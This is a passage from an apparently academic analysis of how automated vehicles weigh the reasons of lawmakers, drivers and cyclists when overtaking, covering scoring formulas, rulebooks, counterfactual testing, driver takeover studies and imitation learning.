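Each pass takes four seconds. For simplicity, this example assumes that the car is at its closest to the cyclist and furthest over the line throughout. For the other six seconds, the car is back in its lane and more than 12 metres ahead of the cyclist, so everyone's score is 1.

In the close pass, the lawmaker's score is e^(−0.06), or 0.94, for four seconds and 1 for the other six, which averages 0.977. The cyclist's safety score is e^(−1.4), or 0.25, for four seconds and 1 for the other six, which averages 0.699. The cyclist's score is not reduced for discomfort because the car has been nearby for less than five seconds, and the driver's score is not reduced because the driver has not waited long enough. With equal weights, the balance term is 1 and the result is the average of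 the three scores.

| Option | Lawmaker | Driver | Cyclist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.977 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.892 |
| Wide pass | 0.879 | 1 | 0.733 | 0.871 |
| Close following | 1 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.842 |
| Distant following | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

Distant following gets a perfect score however long it lasts, because the driver's function counts only the time the car spends within 12 metres of the cyclist. But the commuter wants to pass to avoid being late, and she would be as late following at 13 metres as at 6. A planner could therefore satisfy all three people's functions by following slowly a little further back. An engineer could fix this by measuring the delay itself, for example as the difference between the arrival time on this trajectory and on an empty road.

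Without distant following, the close pass wins. Compared with the wide pass, it costs the cyclist 0.034 and gains the lawmaker 0.098.

### Two slips in the printed formulas

The balance term is meant to discourage weightings that leave somebody out. It multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 minus a measure of how far the weights are from the ideal ones, and the second is the lowest ratio of the weight given to any one person to that person's ideal weight.

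If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two people have 0.2 each, the root-mean-square distance of these weights from the ideal of one third is 0.189. The printed formula divides this by 0.577, the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, to get 0.327, and subtracts that from 1 to get 0.673. It then multiplies by the lowest ratio of a weight to its ideal, which is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6, so the balance term should be about 0.40. Suryana and colleagues give 0.487. They probably left out the division by 0.577, since (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 = 0.487.

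Neither the error nor the balance term affects which trajectory scores highest. The balance term depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every candidate's score by the same number. If someone's weight is 0, every candidate scores 0 and the planner has no basis for choosing. Suryana's thesis suggests that designers who want strict compliance with the law may have to change the balance function as well as the weights. But once the weights are fixed, changing the ideal weights rescales all the scores without changing their order. The balance term could matter when comparing different weightings, but it doesn't stop a person with a full third of the weight from losing every time.

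The companion paper has a more worrying error in the cyclist's safety function. The printed exponent has the wrong sign, so the score rises above 1 as the car gets closer. At 1 metre, the score is about 4 instead of 0.25. A planner that used the printed version would favour trajectories close to cyclists. The simulation probably used the right sign, because Suryana and colleagues report that the scores dropped while the car was close to the cyclist. Their trajectory-scoring paper has the correct function, but the thesis reprints the companion paper with the error.

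### The simulated overtaking

The simulation puts the car behind a cyclist on a two-lane rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The cyclist is doing 5 km/h, about walking pace, so the driver has a stronger case for passing than the commuter has behind a cyclist riding at half her speed. When a score falls below 0.7, the planner generates four trajectories. Three overtake, with a small, medium or large gap, and the fourth stays behind the cyclist.

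With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With the functions as printed, the small-gap pass beats the other two passes mainly because it crosses the line the least, which suits the lawmaker best. Its advantage over them has little to do with the driver, whose score does not depend on the gap. Suryana and colleagues nevertheless describe it as putting the driver first, with limited concern for the cyclist and the lawmaker.

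They then varied the weights. Staying behind won when the lawmaker had most of the weight, the large-gap pass won when the cyclist did, and the small-gap pass won when the driver did. Small changes in the weights could change which option won. In the worked example, if the driver keeps a weight of one third and the planner considers only the two passes, the small-gap pass wins when the cyclist's weight is 0.49 and the large-gap pass wins when it is 0.50. This change in weight barely affects the scores, but it gives the cyclist 1.5 metres more room.

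Suryana and colleagues take these jumps as a sign of how ethically sensitive the choice is. Part of the explanation is simply that a planner choosing among four paths can only jump from one to another. The scoring functions add to the effect. Once the car is over the line, each further half-metre lowers the lawmaker's score by less than the one before, while each extra half-metre of room raises the cyclist's score by more. If moving out a little is worthwhile, moving out further is better still, so the best pass over the line is always the narrowest or the widest available. This fits the published result, in which the medium-gap pass is not clearly the best choice in any region of weights.

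Suryana and colleagues also propose using the method in reverse to infer which weights could have produced a vehicle's choice. They suggest that regulators could examine a vehicle this way without seeing its source code. But as with drivers A, B and C, many different weights produce the same choice, so regulators would have to observe the vehicle's choices in many situations.

In the later version, in Suryana's thesis, the closest pass still scores highest and staying behind still scores lowest. The thesis mentions weighted sums and accumulated costs as alternatives to plain averaging over time, but the simulation still uses the average, and the value 0.487 still appears. Both versions state that the framework does not endorse breaking traffic law and does not determine the right weights, so designers have to find the weights by the methods described above or choose them themselves.

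### Why the close pass wins

The main cause is the shape of the cyclist's safety function. The score falls by 0.18 when a car moves from 8 metres away to 7, but by only 0.05 when it moves from 2 metres to 1, although the second change matters much more to a cyclist. Eight metres may be a sensible threshold for a car behind, but the function uses the same distance for a car alongside, and no car can pass 8 metres away on a road 7 metres wide. Every pass therefore gets a poor safety score, and a wide pass scores only slightly better than a frighteningly close one.

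Averaging over time makes the problem worse because the safe seconds before and after a close pass offset the few dangerous ones. The function doesn't include speed, so a car can raise the cyclist's average by passing faster. In the worked example, cutting the close pass from four seconds to two raises the cyclist's score from 0.699 to 0.849. Calvert and Mecacci's safety term, by contrast, fell as the car's speed rose.

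Oddly, the longer a car has followed a cyclist closely, the less the cyclist's score depends on how much room the car leaves when it passes. The safety score is multiplied by the comfort score, which falls as the car spends more seconds within 8 metres, and the count of seconds never resets to zero. After 12 seconds of close following, the comfort score is about 0.25, so extra room during the pass adds only a quarter as much to the cyclist's score as it would at a comfort score of 1. In the published simulation, the planner generated its trajectories only after a period of following.

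Scoring each trajectory by its worst moment instead of its average would still rank the close pass above the wide one in the worked example, because at the worst moment the wide pass raises the cyclist's score by only 0.09 and lowers the lawmaker's by 0.24. A better function would measure the gap to the side separately. If the cyclist's score fell in a straight line from 1 at a gap of 2 metres to 0 at half a metre, the wide pass would score 0.96 and the close one 0.90 with equal weights.

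The lawmaker's function matters as much. If any crossing of the line scored 0, as the police officer might prefer, both passes would fall below 0.78 and the close follower would beat them with 0.842. The choice between passing and waiting thus depends on the shape an engineer gives this function, even though all the weights stay equal.

### What hard limits would and would not cure

The planning problem in the companion paper has two kinds of hard limit. The vehicle must never leave a safe region, and each person's score must not fall below a minimum. The trajectory-scoring formula includes neither, so safety depends on the planner offering only safe candidates.

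The scores rely heavily on the planner because none of the three reason functions includes oncoming traffic. If a lorry were approaching in the opposite lane, the scores of all the passes would stay the same, and the vehicle would wait only because another part of the software ruled out a collision. On their own, the scores would therefore fail the tracking test in the same way as the car that follows the solid line. The lawmaker's function also gives the same value to crossing the line on a long straight and crossing it just before a blind bend.

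Avoiding the lorry should be a hard limit, because a planner shouldn't weigh a head-on collision against a late arrival. For the cyclist, a minimum gap would rule out the worst passes. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph, and a planner could discard any pass closer than that.

However, a limit doesn't change how the scoring rule ranks the remaining paths. With the functions as printed and equal weights, the planner would choose a gap of 1.5 metres over one of 2.5, because the wider gap still lowers the lawmaker's score by more than it raises the cyclist's. It would therefore pass every cyclist at the legal minimum. Considerate human drivers leave more than the minimum when they can. To do the same, a planner needs a sensible scoring function above the limit as well as the limit itself.

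Using the minimum score of 0.7 as a hard limit would cause the opposite problem, because the car could never pass. The cyclist's safety score reaches 0.7 only when the car is at least 6.2 metres away, and a car on a road 7 metres wide can leave a cyclist little more than 4 metres. The simulated car in the companion paper does overtake, because there a score below the minimum only prompts a search for another path.

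Hard limits can also leave a planner with no permitted path. If a cyclist swerves towards the car during a pass, every available path may briefly break the 1.5-metre limit. The planner must then use scores or a ranking of its limits to pick the least bad path.

### Costs, constraints and shares of risk

Sarah Thornton, Christian Gerdes and their colleagues connected costs and constraints to moral philosophy in *Incorporating ethical considerations into automated vehicle control* (2016). Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, which an engineer can write as costs to add up. Deontologists hold that some duties apply whatever the outcome, and an engineer can write these as constraints. A planner that uses both can treat avoiding a collision as a constraint while weighing a few seconds' delay against a smoother ride.

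The scheme requires designers to specify whether a traffic rule is a constraint or a cost. Gerdes and Thornton argue that automated cars should drive more like people, which favours treating the solid line as a cost. Choosing the size of that cost is then also a moral decision. An engineer might set it lower for an ambulance than for a taxi.

Costs of this kind show less clearly than Suryana and colleagues' reason scores whose reason each term represents. A penalty for driving close to a cyclist could stand for the cyclist's fear, the passenger's wish to avoid a crash or the manufacturer's liability. Tying each term to a named person lets researchers ask that person whether the function is right, though Suryana and colleagues have not yet asked real cyclists or lawmakers.

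In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp present a planner that estimates the risk each trajectory imposes on each road user, calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner combines five principles: minimise total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the risk, and never exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

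The principles can favor different ways of passing the cyclist. Suppose a close pass imposes 8 units of risk on the cyclist and none on anyone else, while a wide pass on a road with a slightly restricted view imposes 2 on the cyclist, 3 on the car's passenger and 4 on a driver who might be coming the other way.

| | Close pass | Wide pass | Principle favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 8 | 9 | Close pass |
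| Risk to the worst-off person | 8 | 4 | Wide pass |
| Gap between the most and least exposed | 8 | 2 | Wide pass |
| Within a maximum of 6 per person | No | Yes | Wide pass |

Reason scores would miss this because they have no term for a driver who might be coming the other way. Engineers can also check risk estimates against crash records. But risk covers only harm, which is a weakness for everyday driving. The planner needs other terms for the commuter's meeting and the double yellow line, which cause most of the disagreement in the running case.

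Geisslinger and his co-authors still have to decide how much each principle counts. Lukas Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo replied to them in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to Suryana, critics say such planners lack transparency about how designers select ethical principles and resolve conflicts between them, and about how the resulting decisions fit the law and public expectations. This matters because, in the table, a planner that gave total risk enough weight and set no maximum would choose the close pass, and its designers could still claim that it applied principles of fairness.

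Suryana offers reason scores partly as an answer to that criticism, and they do make some trade-offs visible, such as when a path scores badly for the lawmaker and well for the driver. But the framework doesn't specify how to choose the people, their functions and their weights, so much the same criticism applies to it. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) argue in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* that the problem starts earlier, because existing frameworks often rely on a single ethical theory, which limits them and leads to conflicting outcomes. They propose augmented utilitarianism, which requires designers to first define the morally relevant attributes of a situation.

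Researchers already test planners with scores that combine limits and averages. The extended predictive driver model score (EPDMS) rates a trajectory by multiplying several factors, which drop to 0 for serious faults such as leaving the drivable area or running a red light. It then multiplies the result by a weighted average, in which progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, and lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2. Driving against the direction of traffic can halve the score or reduce it to 0, which is a heavy penalty for a vehicle that enters the oncoming lane to overtake a cyclist.

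*DriveCritic* (2025) examines how EPDMS rates skilled human driving in difficult situations and finds that the score often diverges from human preferences. EPDMS may heavily penalise a small move out of lane that creates a safe gap to the side, and it may reward an aggressive path that ignores a stop sign. Its lane penalty resembles the fault in the worked example, since both scores penalise crossing a line more than they reward the room it creates. *DriveCritic* proposes a more context-aware evaluator that uses a vision-language model. This could take account of a bend or a nervous cyclist that no formula includes, but it loses the main advantage of reason scores, that a reader can find their mistakes with a calculator.

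### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

A rulebook, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed for automated vehicles in 2019, ranks rules by importance instead of weighting them. Each rule has a score for how badly a trajectory violates it. The planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first, and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two example rules work similarly.

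Three rules could apply in the cyclist case: leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres ("room"), do not cross the solid line ("line"), and do not get stuck ("progress"). The planner chooses between the close pass, the wide pass and following at 13 metres. The rules can be ranked in six ways.

| Order of importance | Winner |
|---|---|
| Room, line, progress | Following |
| Room, progress, line | Wide pass |
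| Line, room, progress | Following |
| Line, progress, room | Following |
| Progress, room, line | Wide pass |
| Progress, line, room | Close pass |

When the reasons are ranked, the close pass wins only if the cyclist's room comes last. This is much better than averaging, under which the close pass won even when the cyclist's reason counted as much as anyone's. A ranking is also easier to debate in public than a set of weights, because people can discuss whether a cyclist's room matters more than a road marking without knowing what a weight of 0.49 does. The typical ranking in the Delft interviews gives the first order in the table, which keeps the car behind the cyclist, although most of the specialists who volunteered a view on the case favoured passing.

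That mismatch shows the main drawback of a strict ranking. Under the first order, the car stays behind the line whether the delay is ten seconds or an hour. People rarely reason this way. Designers can soften the effect by allowing small violations of a rule or by writing exceptions into it, as Britain has done for slow cyclists. Somebody has to choose how large a violation to allow, so writing the rules still involves some weighing of reasons.

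A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. Designers can leave two rules unranked when they have no good reason to put one above the other, but the planner then cannot always determine which of two trajectories is better. ScenicRules' *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, which documents software for comparing a rulebook's rankings with people's preferences, classes such pairs of trajectories as incomparable, along with pairs in which neither trajectory breaks any rule. This fits Kozlovski's point that reasons may not single out one best action. A weighted sum, by contrast, almost always ranks one trajectory higher, even if the scores are nearly equal. The vehicle still has to do something when trajectories are incomparable, so its designers need another way to choose, such as preferring the path closest to what it is already doing.

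The ScenicRules software also searches for the rule priorities and parameters, such as distance thresholds, that best match human preferences. It measures accuracy only on pairs where people preferred one trajectory, which avoids some of the noise from forced choices. But a ranking tuned this way reflects the judges' preferences. If the judges were impatient and seldom cycled, the search could rank progress first and the cyclist's space last. The rulebook would then select the close pass, even though its designers could read the ranking that led to it.

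## Detecting where the vehicle's reasons differ from the driver's

Engineers who write a planner themselves can read its weights or rankings. Regulators, owners and accident investigators usually see only what the car does, as do engineers when a neural network does the planning. They have to infer which considerations shaped the car's behaviour, and then ask whether a driver would have acted on the same ones.

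The natural first step is to compare what a car and a driver do in the same situation, but this comparison alone doesn't identify their reasons. In the cyclist case, the car stays on its side of the double yellow line and the driver passes. This difference has several possible causes, which need different repairs. Even when a car and a driver behave identically, they may be responding to different things.

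### Why the car stays behind

In this example, the road is straight and clearly visible, and the opposite lane is empty. The car normally travels at 50 km/h, and the cyclist rides at 25. Staying behind until the line ends would delay the commuter by 30 seconds, and if she were driving, she would cross the line and pass.

One possible cause is that a reason is missing from the planner. If the planner has no term for delay, nothing counts in favour of passing, and the car will follow the cyclist however long the delay. Another is that the perception software leaves out a fact the planner needs. The cyclist may wave the car past, but if the software has no category for a wave, the planner will treat him like any other cyclist. Adjusting the existing weights won't help in either case, so an engineer has to add the missing term or category.

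Alternatively, the planner may include all the driver's reasons but weight them differently. Suppose she considers crossing the line about as bad as losing 20 seconds, while the planner penalizes it as much as five minutes of delay. If the delay is between the two, she passes and the car waits. A hard constraint against crossing is the extreme case, because the car then waits however long the delay. If the planner's weight is wrong, an engineer can change it. But a developer who has chosen the traffic code as the standard will conclude that the driver should have waited.

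Even when the planner weighs everything as the driver does, the car may be unable to pass safely where she could. To pass this cyclist, the car has to gain about 30 metres on him, which takes a little over four seconds. In that time the car covers 60 metres, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 60, so whoever passes needs to know that at least 120 metres of the opposite lane are clear. The driver can see much further, but if the car's sensors detect oncoming vehicles reliably only up to 100 metres, it should wait. The car and the driver would still act on the same considerations, so this isn't a disparity. An engineer who mistook it for one and lowered the penalty for crossing into the opposite lane could make the car pull out in front of a vehicle it had not detected.

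Finally, the car may do what the driver does for a different reason. Suppose the double line runs round a bend. The driver waits because she can't see round it, and the car waits because the line is solid. After a road crew resurfaces the bend but before it repaints the line, the driver still waits, but the car pulls out if nothing in its planner represents the length of road in view.

Comparing actions alone misses this last kind of disparity. Suppose an engineer compares the car with the driver at 1,000 solid lines, and in 980 cases the driver also waits, because the road bends or lorries are coming. The car matches her 98% of the time, and the 20 mismatches all occur on clear roads, where the car is merely slow. The comparison doesn't include the dangerous situation, a bend without a line. Even a higher score would not be reassuring, because a car that follows the markings will agree with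 careful drivers wherever the markings match the danger.

### Changing one fact at a time

A tester can separate these cases by changing only one fact in the scene and seeing whether the car's choice changes as the driver's does, which directly tests the tracking condition.

The table compares the driver with four invented cars, each with one peculiarity, across four changes to the clear, straight road. The last car passes anything slower than its set speed whenever the opposite lane is clear, however little time this saves.

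| Scene | Driver | No term for delay | Line counts as five minutes | Detects oncoming cars only to 100 m | Passes to regain its set speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Passes | Waits | Waits | Waits | Passes |
| Line removed | Passes | Waits | **Passes** | Waits | Passes |
| Oncoming car added | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Cyclist speeds up to 45 km/h | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits | **Passes** |
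| Cyclist slows to 10 km/h | Passes | Waits | Waits | **Passes** | Passes |

In the scene as described, three of the cars wait, each for a different reason. If the line is removed, only the car with the heavy penalty passes. If the cyclist slows to 10 km/h, only the car with short-range sensors passes, because it can overtake in under three seconds and needs only about 75 metres of clear road. The car with no term for delay waits in every scene.

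The car that passes to regain its set speed does what the driver does in every scene but one. When the cyclist speeds up to 45 km/h, following him to the end of the line adds only about three seconds. The driver no longer has much reason to pass, but the car still pulls out. A tester who had only removed the line and added an oncoming car would have concluded that the car shared the driver's reasons.

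Adding an oncoming car doesn't distinguish any of these cars from the others, but it is still the first change to try, because a car that passes anyway is dangerous whatever its other reasons are. A car with a hard constraint against crossing the line would behave exactly like the car with the five-minute penalty throughout the table. To tell them apart, the tester would have to lengthen the line until following the cyclist delayed the car by more than five minutes.

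Testers learn more by varying a fact gradually. If they place an oncoming car at 500 metres and bring it closer in steps, they can find the distance at which the driver is no longer willing to pass and the distance at which the automated car is no longer willing. If the automated car stops passing at 300 metres and drivers stop at 250, it is a little more cautious than they are. If it is willing to pass until the gap shrinks to 100 metres, it is relying on the oncoming driver to brake, because the pass needs 120 metres.

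The comparison also needs answers from drivers, because engineers who supply those answers themselves are testing the car against their own opinions. Drivers could face the same altered scenes in a choice experiment or a simulator. Their answers would differ, so the car would have to be compared with a range of them. An unusual answer from the car isn't necessarily a fault, since drivers can be wrong about what their reasons support.

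Changing exactly one fact is difficult. Testers mostly use simulation because they can't repaint a public road for each trial. If a tester deletes the line from the camera image but not from the car's stored map, a car that waits may still be responding to the line. A neural network may also react to traces left by the editing. Agreement in every altered scene supports a conclusion only about the facts the tester thought to alter. *CARE-Drive*, the framework for testing vision-language models, also examines whether decisions vary with reasons, but it supplies the human reasons explicitly.

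### What a takeover shows

Drivers already take over when they dislike what an assistance system does, and the car can record each takeover. If the commuter takes the wheel and passes the cyclist, she is rejecting the car's choice, but the takeover alone doesn't show why. The car may leave out a reason that matters to her, weigh the same reasons differently, or be unable to overtake. She may also distrust the car, be in more of a hurry than usual, be bored, or be about to turn into a side road.

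In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected records of 16,446 moments when a level 2 system switched off, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America. They used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that sometimes controlled the car and sometimes only recorded what the factory system did. Each record contains video and sensor data from the ten seconds before and after the switch-off.

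About 60% of the takeovers were easy to explain because the driver was turning (4,192 cases), stopping at a traffic light, stop sign or similar control (3,090), or changing lanes (2,581). Many of these show only that the system could not do what the driver had planned. Wang and Zhou set them aside and, after reviewing the videos, analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was continuing along its lane or behind another vehicle. Sorting takeovers involves judgement, and a second round of labelling on 325 clips agreed with the first in 79% of cases.

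This filter would probably have excluded the commuter's takeover. Passing a cyclist across a double line is a visible move out of the lane, so reviewers would have classed it as a lane change. The filter makes sense for studying how drivers brake, but it discards the takeovers most likely to show a disagreement about overtaking.

For braking, Wang and Zhou compare the car with a model of human drivers. Their central quantity is looming, the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. They fitted an equation to 822 cases in which a driver had just taken over and was still following the same vehicle:

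braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^(−0.22) × looming

Here *v* is the car's speed in metres per second and *s* is the gap in metres. The model also includes a short delay. In the model, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, would brake at about 2.3 metres per second squared. Wang and Zhou then simulated one second of this model driver, starting from the car's actual position in the period before the takeover. If the real car ended that second with more looming than the modelled car, it had braked less than people typically do.

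They applied this to 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on another vehicle, 308 of which ended with the system switching off. Each extra 0.01 per second of looming, compared with the model, raised the odds of a switch-off in the next quarter-second by about 20%. The excess was below 0.015 in nine out of ten intervals, so it seldom raised the odds by more than about 30%. Adding the excess to a model that already included speeds and gaps raised its score for separating switch-offs from other moments only from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

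Drivers are somewhat more likely to take over when a car brakes less than people do, as we would expect if some takeovers show a real difference between the car and the driver. But the effect is small, and the model may exaggerate normal human caution because it describes people who had just decided to intervene.

Some takeovers suggest that the car was missing a fact. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the other vehicle was visible on the video but absent, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. This looks like a failure of perception, but the recordings do not include which vehicle the factory system selected to follow, so Wang and Zhou do not say which component was responsible.

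Records of a vehicle's movement seldom show why the driver acted, so some researchers ask drivers directly. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), 17 drivers recorded spoken notes on their takeovers while using a system that controls speed and takes account of the road ahead. Most of them were correcting behaviour they were unhappy with, and all 17 said they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less often.

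Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, distinguish mandatory takeovers, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones. The team, most of whom work for Porsche, say that in earlier road trials drivers mostly intervened voluntarily, to adjust the speed to their taste when no other traffic was involved. One driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two successive speed limits, and explained that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly.

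The same driver also regularly intervened at certain bends but not at similar ones. If the reason were a general preference for taking bends faster or slower, drivers would intervene at all similar bends. They may be responding to something the researchers did not record, such as a hidden driveway or a bad surface, or they may have formed a habit at those bends.

Schwager and colleagues used such interventions to adjust the car's speed. Their algorithm averages the car's planned speed with the speed the driver chose, and starts the change a little earlier because drivers react late and overcorrect. In a simulator, 43 participants were more satisfied with the adaptive version and intervened less often. The algorithm reduces the difference in behaviour without identifying the reason for it, which may be enough for comfort on an empty road. The method is riskier when the driver's reason is bad.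 The system normally uses the legal limit as its set speed, but when a driver changes the set speed, the algorithm copies the change directly. A driver who adds 5 km/h on a stretch of road could teach the car to speed there.

Distrust can also cause a takeover. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, whose reasons for switching off concerned their own state, their view of the automation and the behaviour of other road users. Drivers may intervene because they think they would handle a manoeuvre more safely than the car. They may be right, but a nervous driver who takes over when the car is about to pass a cyclist with plenty of room gives the same signal as one who prevents a close pass. Systems can also switch themselves off, partly because of how they assess the driver. Of Wang and Zhou's 308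 switch-offs, 12 had no recorded action by the driver.

A takeover can be a sign that control is working as it should. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses the idea of a moral operational design domain, within which a system should track the reasons people set. When the system leaves that domain, control and responsibility should pass properly to a person. A car that follows the cyclist lawfully and lets the commuter decide whether to cross the line might meet this requirement, although it would still not share her reasons.

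Drivers may disagree with what the car does and still not intervene. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 online clips of incidents such as swerving and abrupt braking. They classed the driving as level 3, though they included Tesla's system, which is level 2. They showed people with driving licences some of the clips, cut off 0.4 seconds before the incident. The viewers anticipated trouble in only 61 of 189 responses. They could not feel the car move, and some incidents may have been impossible to foresee. Still, a driver who does not see what the car is about to do cannot object to it in time. Others may notice and decide that taking over isn't worth the effort.

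Takeovers are therefore more useful for choosing situations to test than for counting disparities. If drivers keep taking over behind cyclists, an engineer can look at what they did next. If they passed wide on clear roads, the engineer can reconstruct those scenes in simulation and remove the line or add an oncoming car. If they turned off at the next junction, the takeovers probably had little to do with the cyclist. Asking drivers immediately afterwards, as the study with spoken notes did, would help distinguish a temporary mood from a settled view about overtaking.

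### Merging with an automated car

People in other cars cannot take over an automated vehicle, but they have to work out what it is about to do. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) studied this on a simulated motorway in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. They tested an interaction-aware controller, which predicts how a human driver will respond to each manoeuvre it could make and uses those predictions to choose one. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues developed the controller, and Scarì's team at Delft adjusted it for their simulator.

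Twenty people took part in ten pairs, each with a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset. One car was on the motorway and the other on a slip road. Cruise control set the cars' speeds until the merging lane began, and then the drivers took full control. Each participant drove 40 trials, ten for each combination of road (motorway or slip road) and other car (driven by the other participant or automated). The researchers told the participants that they would meet only each other. They gave the automated cars different colours but did not mention this.

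The automated car's outcomes were nearly as good as a human driver's. Participants had 3 collisions with each other and 11 with the automated car, reported as rates of about 1% and 3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each human encounter involved two participants, so the 400 human trials seem to have been only 200 separate encounters. That would make the human collision rate 1.5% and the gap smaller. Who went first did not differ significantly between human and automated partners when the participant was on the motorway, but it did when the participant was on the slip road (p = 0.024).

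The participants' experience differed more. They spent significantly longer looking at the automated car than at a human driver, whichever lane they were in. Scarì and colleagues interpret this as extra mental effort. Participants reported how safe they felt throughout each trial by pressing buttons on the wheel, and they reported feeling safe less often after merging with the automated car. The researchers stress this result particularly for the slip road.

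Thirteen of the 20 participants said they noticed differences between cars of different colours. One said an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Some responded by speeding up to get ahead, and more by keeping their distance. But the questionnaire asked directly whether cars of different colours behaved differently, which may have encouraged people to remember differences.

The simulator had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to look around, and tiredness from wearing the headset may have made them do this less in later trials. Network delays may have shifted the cars' positions slightly. Most participants were students and researchers at a technical university, and the results cover one controller in one scenario. The researchers left the 14 collisions out of the later analysis, so the findings on looking time and perceived safety apply only to merges that ended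 without a crash.

These findings show that similar outcomes can conceal differences that other drivers notice, but they don't establish that the controller acted on different reasons. Participants mentioned uneven acceleration and skidding, which could have come from poor control of the car as easily as from the controller's priorities. Here too, the researchers could change one fact, by having the human driver slow down to let the automated car in, and see whether the car accepts the gap as a person would. If it hesitated even when the gap was large, they could check whether the planner had assigned too little value to merging or the car had failed to carry out its plan smoothly.

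### Watching the scores while driving

Tests reveal these differences after the car has been designed, and takeover records reveal them after a driver has lost patience and taken control. Suryana and colleagues also tried to detect them as the car drives. Their supervision system calculates the reason scores for the lawmaker, the driver and the cyclist at every step, and if any score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path. The planner normally gives prohibited areas such as the opposite lane a high penalty, much as it does obstacles, but it can temporarily lower that penalty when it replans.

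A simulation of the road scene with the slow cyclist compared the same controller with and without supervision. Without supervision, the car followed the cyclist to the end, speeding up and braking, and took 35 seconds. The lawmaker's score remained high, the cyclist's declined unevenly, and the driver's dropped almost to zero. With supervision, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds the driver's score fell below 0.7, and the planner produced a path that briefly crossed into the opposite lane. The car passed the cyclist, returned to its lane and reached its destination after 18 seconds. The scores fell during the pass and then all returned to 1.

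The timing of the trigger depends mostly on numbers that the researchers set by hand. The driver's score starts to fall after 10 seconds close behind the cyclist and, with the printed formula, reaches 0.7 at about 11.8 seconds, close to the reported 11.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would delay replanning by less than two seconds, while raising the driver's assumed patience from 10 seconds to 30 would delay it by 20. Suryana and colleagues discuss the choice of threshold and suggest basing it on human data, but the patience setting matters much more in this scene. The most useful data to collect would therefore be how long drivers say they would wait behind a cyclist.

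The supervisor can detect that the car is neglecting a reason only if someone has already written that reason down. If the car follows at 13 metres, just beyond the range of the driver's formula, the supervisor reports no problem, even though the driver would want to pass. It also can't detect when a car does the right thing for the wrong reason. On the bend, it gives the same score to a car that waits because of the line and a car that waits because of the view.

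It can also raise an alarm when there is no disparity. If a row of lorries filled the opposite lane, most drivers would wait, and they would not fault the car for staying behind even if they wanted to be on time. But the scores ignore oncoming traffic, so the supervisor would request a new path at the same moment as on an empty road. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds do not capture how drivers judge oncoming traffic or visibility on hilly roads, and their only test scene had no oncoming traffic.

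Overtaking should also set off the alarm, because the cyclist's safety score falls to 0.7 or below during every pass on the simulated road. Under the stated rule, the planner should then start looking for another path halfway through every pass, even a careful one. A working system would need to treat a brief drop during a wide pass differently from a long decline while following the cyclist.

The supervisor also has no rule for choosing the new path. Suryana and colleagues say that it signals a problem but does not resolve the conflict between the people concerned, and they leave the choice of path to future work. The same alarm can require opposite responses. If the driver's score has fallen, passing may be appropriate, but if the cyclist's score has fallen because the car is too close behind, the car could drop back. Lowering the penalty for using the opposite lane makes a pass more likely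 in both cases. The researchers' formula for scoring trajectories could be used to choose the path, but with equal weights it gave the highest score to the pass that left the cyclist the least room.

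## Testing whether a learned driving model acts on the reasons it gives

Suryana and colleagues' supervisor requires reasons written as formulas, which driving systems built around a single neural network do not have. Some of these networks generate a sentence explaining each manoeuvre. A regulator could learn the reasons from that sentence if it described what had shaped the manoeuvre, and researchers have recently begun to test whether it does.

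### Copying drivers without their reasons

In imitation learning, an engineer gives a network examples of driving instead of writing a planner's cost function. The network receives the camera images from one moment of a recording and predicts the path the driver took next. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions are close to what the drivers did. If the drivers wait behind cyclists on bends with solid lines, the network learns to wait there too, but it doesn't learn whether they waited because of the bend or the line.

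A network can even learn to rely on a cue that never influenced the drivers. In the standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), two identical networks learn to brake from the same recordings. One sees the driver's whole view, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings well, but on the road the first network brakes only when the light is on. Since the light stays off until the car brakes, the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

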